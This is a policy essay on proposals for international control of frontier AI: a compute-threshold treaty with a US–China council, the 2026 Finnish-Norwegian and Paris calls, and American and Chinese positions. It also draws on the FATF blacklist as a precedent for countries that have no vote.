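
The proposal limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model, measured in arithmetical operations (FLOP). It bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs prior approval, and anything smaller is unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week at full speed to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Some models had passed the upper limit by 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴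 operations.

Under Article III of the proposed agreement, an Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would carry out the agreement. The United States and China would be the Council's first members. They would act by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the computing limits, the number of chips that triggers monitoring, or the boundary of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so one refusal is enough to end it. Article III does not settle whether a Council member could veto the change sooner, though its general veto clause suggests that one could.

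Limits may have to change often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. To hold ability constant for three years, the Council would have to lower the upper limit 27-fold, from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² operations. A government could therefore join under one limit and soon be bound by a much stricter one.

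Governments outside the Council have no vote on these changes. The Council can invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but Article III does not entitle them to an invitation, notice of an ordinary change, time to comment or written reasons. They do not pay towards the regular budget, which Council members fund, so they also lack a donor's influence. They can use a dispute process under a later article. The commentary on Article III compares the Council with the IAEA's board, but the countries that would have to follow the AI rules do not elect any of the Council's members.

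Suppose a French company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations, and France has joined the agreement. The company must report the plan and open all its training code and data to the technical body's staff. American and Chinese inspectors then have to approve the run in writing at the company's premises, and either can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their answer and does not require them to explain a refusal or hear the company. Even after approval, the technical body can pause the run for as long as it considers necessary if it sees worrying behaviour. Under the EU's AI Act, by comparison, the same company would be told the exact grounds for a measure, have a chance to reply and be able to go to court.

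The draft protects the company's secrets more carefully. Staff see the company's data under supervision, the system logs their access, and inspectors may not remove any storage device. But the technical body must also share information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments, whose companies may compete with the French developer.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council is practical because no agreement would work without the United States and China, and fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. Other powerful states could join later. They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies measures that would otherwise be excessive. Someone who accepts that estimate may consider the missing comment period a minor flaw, but a government that considers the danger remote would see two rivals taking control of everyone else's research.

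Adding the missing rights would slow decisions only slightly, however, and each leading power would keep its veto over the rules. The Council could publish its reasons after an emergency change and give 60 days' notice of an ordinary one. Inspectors could have two weeks to decide whether to approve a training run, and a second pair could review any refusal.

Small size also creates a problem between the two leaders. The Council approves surprise inspections by consensus, so on a plain reading of Article III either country could block an inspection of its own facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by barring both the country that demands a surprise inspection and the country to be inspected from any vote to stop it. The draft instead relies on the two powers watching each other with their own satellites and spies, which does little for countries that have neither.

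Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase confidence and transparency.

### What leaders asked for in 2026

Political proposals have been less detailed. In July 2026 Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. From the start, such a forum would include the country with the most frontier developers. Other governments would have to trust the United States not to use its position against them, and the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June had given them a reason for doubt. The order did not single out Europeans, but the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision in which Europe had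 no say and which it could not appeal.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a broader appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 21 national leaders and ministers from 20 countries as its first signatories, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

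These three functions need different amounts of consent. A government can attend a meeting about a dangerous model without giving anything up. Following a common standard may require a new law. Consent to verification is the hardest to get, because foreign experts would have to see something that a company or security agency wants to keep private. The leaders could agree on all three at once because they only promised to explore them.

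The call settles almost nothing about voting, binding force or withdrawal. The AFP report *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures, but the call binds nobody. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime. Guterres endorsed the proposal the same day, according to *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

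The number of signatories matters less than which governments are missing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Only five of the Network's ten members were on the original list: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The other five already test models with these governments but had not joined their call for a stronger institution.

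Some of them may have preferred to lead their own initiative. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested this explanation for France and Britain, and later events fit it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to pursue common standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. France held a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September and then wrote its own text.

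President Macron announced the Paris call on 9 November after an online meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It therefore treats companies as partners, while the September call mostly treats them as the parties to be tested. That probably made it easier for ten companies to sign. The Paris call leaves unclear what happens if companies and governments disagree about a test.

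Of the six governments that signed in Paris, all but France had already backed the September call. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) does not list their countries among the signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges and stressed that countries could choose different ways to oversee models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A government with that view might join a body that compares test results but refuse to join one that imposes a single threshold.

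Under the Paris call, companies promise to disclose known risks and prepare ways to shut a model down. Non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, which would help countries that cannot run their own tests. But Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs classifies it as a diplomatic statement in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Governments normally use this form when they do not want to create legal duties.

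The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate series of talks open to every UN member. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), this was the first time the whole UN membership had met specifically on the subject. Governments use the Dialogue to exchange views, and it does not adopt rules. The independent scientific panel that advises it published its first short report on the day of the September call. Governments also planned to discuss AI at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November, at a UN meeting on 15 December, and at a second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

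With so many meetings, a government can support AI safety in several places without accepting a binding rule in any of them. The meetings could still help prepare such a rule if they worked on the same text. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted shared tests for loss of control, a system for reporting serious incidents, and ways for states to check one another's promises. The weapons ban would be easier to accept than a general limit on AI because nearly all governments have already renounced biological weapons.

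### The positions of Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. That panel can only summarise evidence, so an administration that opposes it is unlikely to accept a UN body that can delay an American model.

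The United States does accept looser arrangements. It belongs to the Network, and it sent Bessent to the Paris meeting without signing the text. It has also been willing to deal directly with China. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that on 20 September officials from both countries promised further talks on AI safety. Axios reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue, and Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presumably these arrangements appeal partly because either side can stop taking part at any time.

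China supports international AI institutions more openly, though it signed neither the September call nor the Paris text. In October 2023 it published principles stating that every country, whatever its size, has an equal right to develop AI, and opposing exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing technology and helping developing countries, so China's support for the organisation would not imply that it accepts foreign testers in its companies.

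Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to accept the designs in the table. A majority vote among UN members could go against the United States, and American officials would see a shared veto with China as giving up their country's lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up that lead. China would gain equal status on the two-member Council, but the Council would be hard to reconcile with China's promise of an equal voice for developing countries. China may also suspect that any system based on tracking chips is another version of the American export controls it has long opposed.

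The two governments' interests overlap most on accidents. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital during a test, both would want to know quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. They could agree on what to report and how fast, then exchange test methods once the reporting had worked in a real incident. This would leave other countries out at first. A shared evaluation body could offer to receive the same reports, so that a Brazilian hospital affected by the incident would not have to rely on either government to tell it.

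### Governments without a vote

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and a body led by the governments that host such developers could bind the others in practice without giving them a say. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did something similar in banking. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and in 1990 it issued 40 recommendations for national laws. It had fewer than 30 member governments in early 2000, when it published 25 criteria for judging non-member countries.

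That June the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Israel, Russia and the Pacific island of Niue. It added eight more in 2001. Members told their banks to take special care with customers from the listed places and threatened further measures against any that made no progress. The FATF asked members to apply such measures to only three of the 23: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Private banks applied much of the remaining pressure. Some American banks stopped transferring dollars to Niue, which had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, because its business was not worth the risk to them.

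The blacklist changed laws quickly. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama passed reforms and left it within a year, and Myanmar, the last country on it, came off in October 2006. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also made governments more eager to track terrorist money, so the list was not the only cause. Evidence that the list reduced money laundering is much weaker. The political scientist Jason Sharman, who studied several developing countries, concluded that they had adopted the rules mainly because they feared for their reputation and their access to banks, not because they expected less crime.

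The listed governments resented being held to rules they had not helped to write. They also suspected a double standard, because FATF members reviewed one another while the list covered only outsiders. FATF did occasionally discipline its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, which Austria then abolished. But when Sharman later tried to set up anonymous companies in many countries, he found it easier in the United States and Britain than in several small offshore centres. Governments that had rewritten their laws to satisfy those two members could reasonably feel they had been treated unfairly.

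The FATF stopped adding countries to its blacklist in 2002, while the IMF and the World Bank tested their own, more cooperative reviews. Since 2007 the FATF has used the same procedure for members and non-members. Turkey and South Africa, both members, have since spent time under increased monitoring. Non-members can take part in reviews through regional bodies. Russia became a full member in 2003, three years after the FATF had blacklisted it. But full membership remains small, so most of the roughly 200 jurisdictions that follow the rules have no direct vote on them.

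An AI blacklist could work through cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run models, in the way the FATF's blacklist worked through banks. Suppose an AI body refused to certify Kenya because it had no office for investigating AI incidents. The members might only ask cloud companies to check Kenyan customers more carefully. But if each check cost a cloud company $2,000 and a typical Kenyan start-up earned it $1,000 of profit a year, the company would save money by dropping the start-up. Kenya would lose access to AI that its hospitals and schools use, even though no government had decided to cut it off.

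The members could limit this damage by paying for the missing office before judging it, as the ozone treaty's fund paid poorer countries' costs. They could also review themselves first. If the United States and Britain had to publish their own failures under the same criteria, they would have a reason to make the criteria fair and achievable, and Kenya would find the result easier to accept. Kenyan officials should be able to reply before the body publishes its decision, since the cloud companies may leave before it corrects a mistake.

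Countries without frontier developers have some bargaining power before they join. The Netherlands hosts ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues would allow states with this kind of leverage to be added to their Council. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept outside inspections, as it already does for nuclear facilities. Taiwan would then have some of the heaviest duties of any government but no formal voice. A formal right to be heard whenever the Council changed a rule on chip production would partly make up for this, if China agreed to it.

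Sierra Leone has no such industry and a small market. Its leader attended the Paris meeting, but the country would have little influence in a body that allocated influence by computing power or budget contributions. It could expect membership to bring access to expertise and to evaluations it can trust, which is close to the requests in the September call. It would also need a way to insist on these benefits, such as elected seats distributed among the world's regions, as in the IAEA's statute. If African members shared two seats on an AI body's council, their delegates could ask for a test in Krio or Kiswahili and put the request to a vote.
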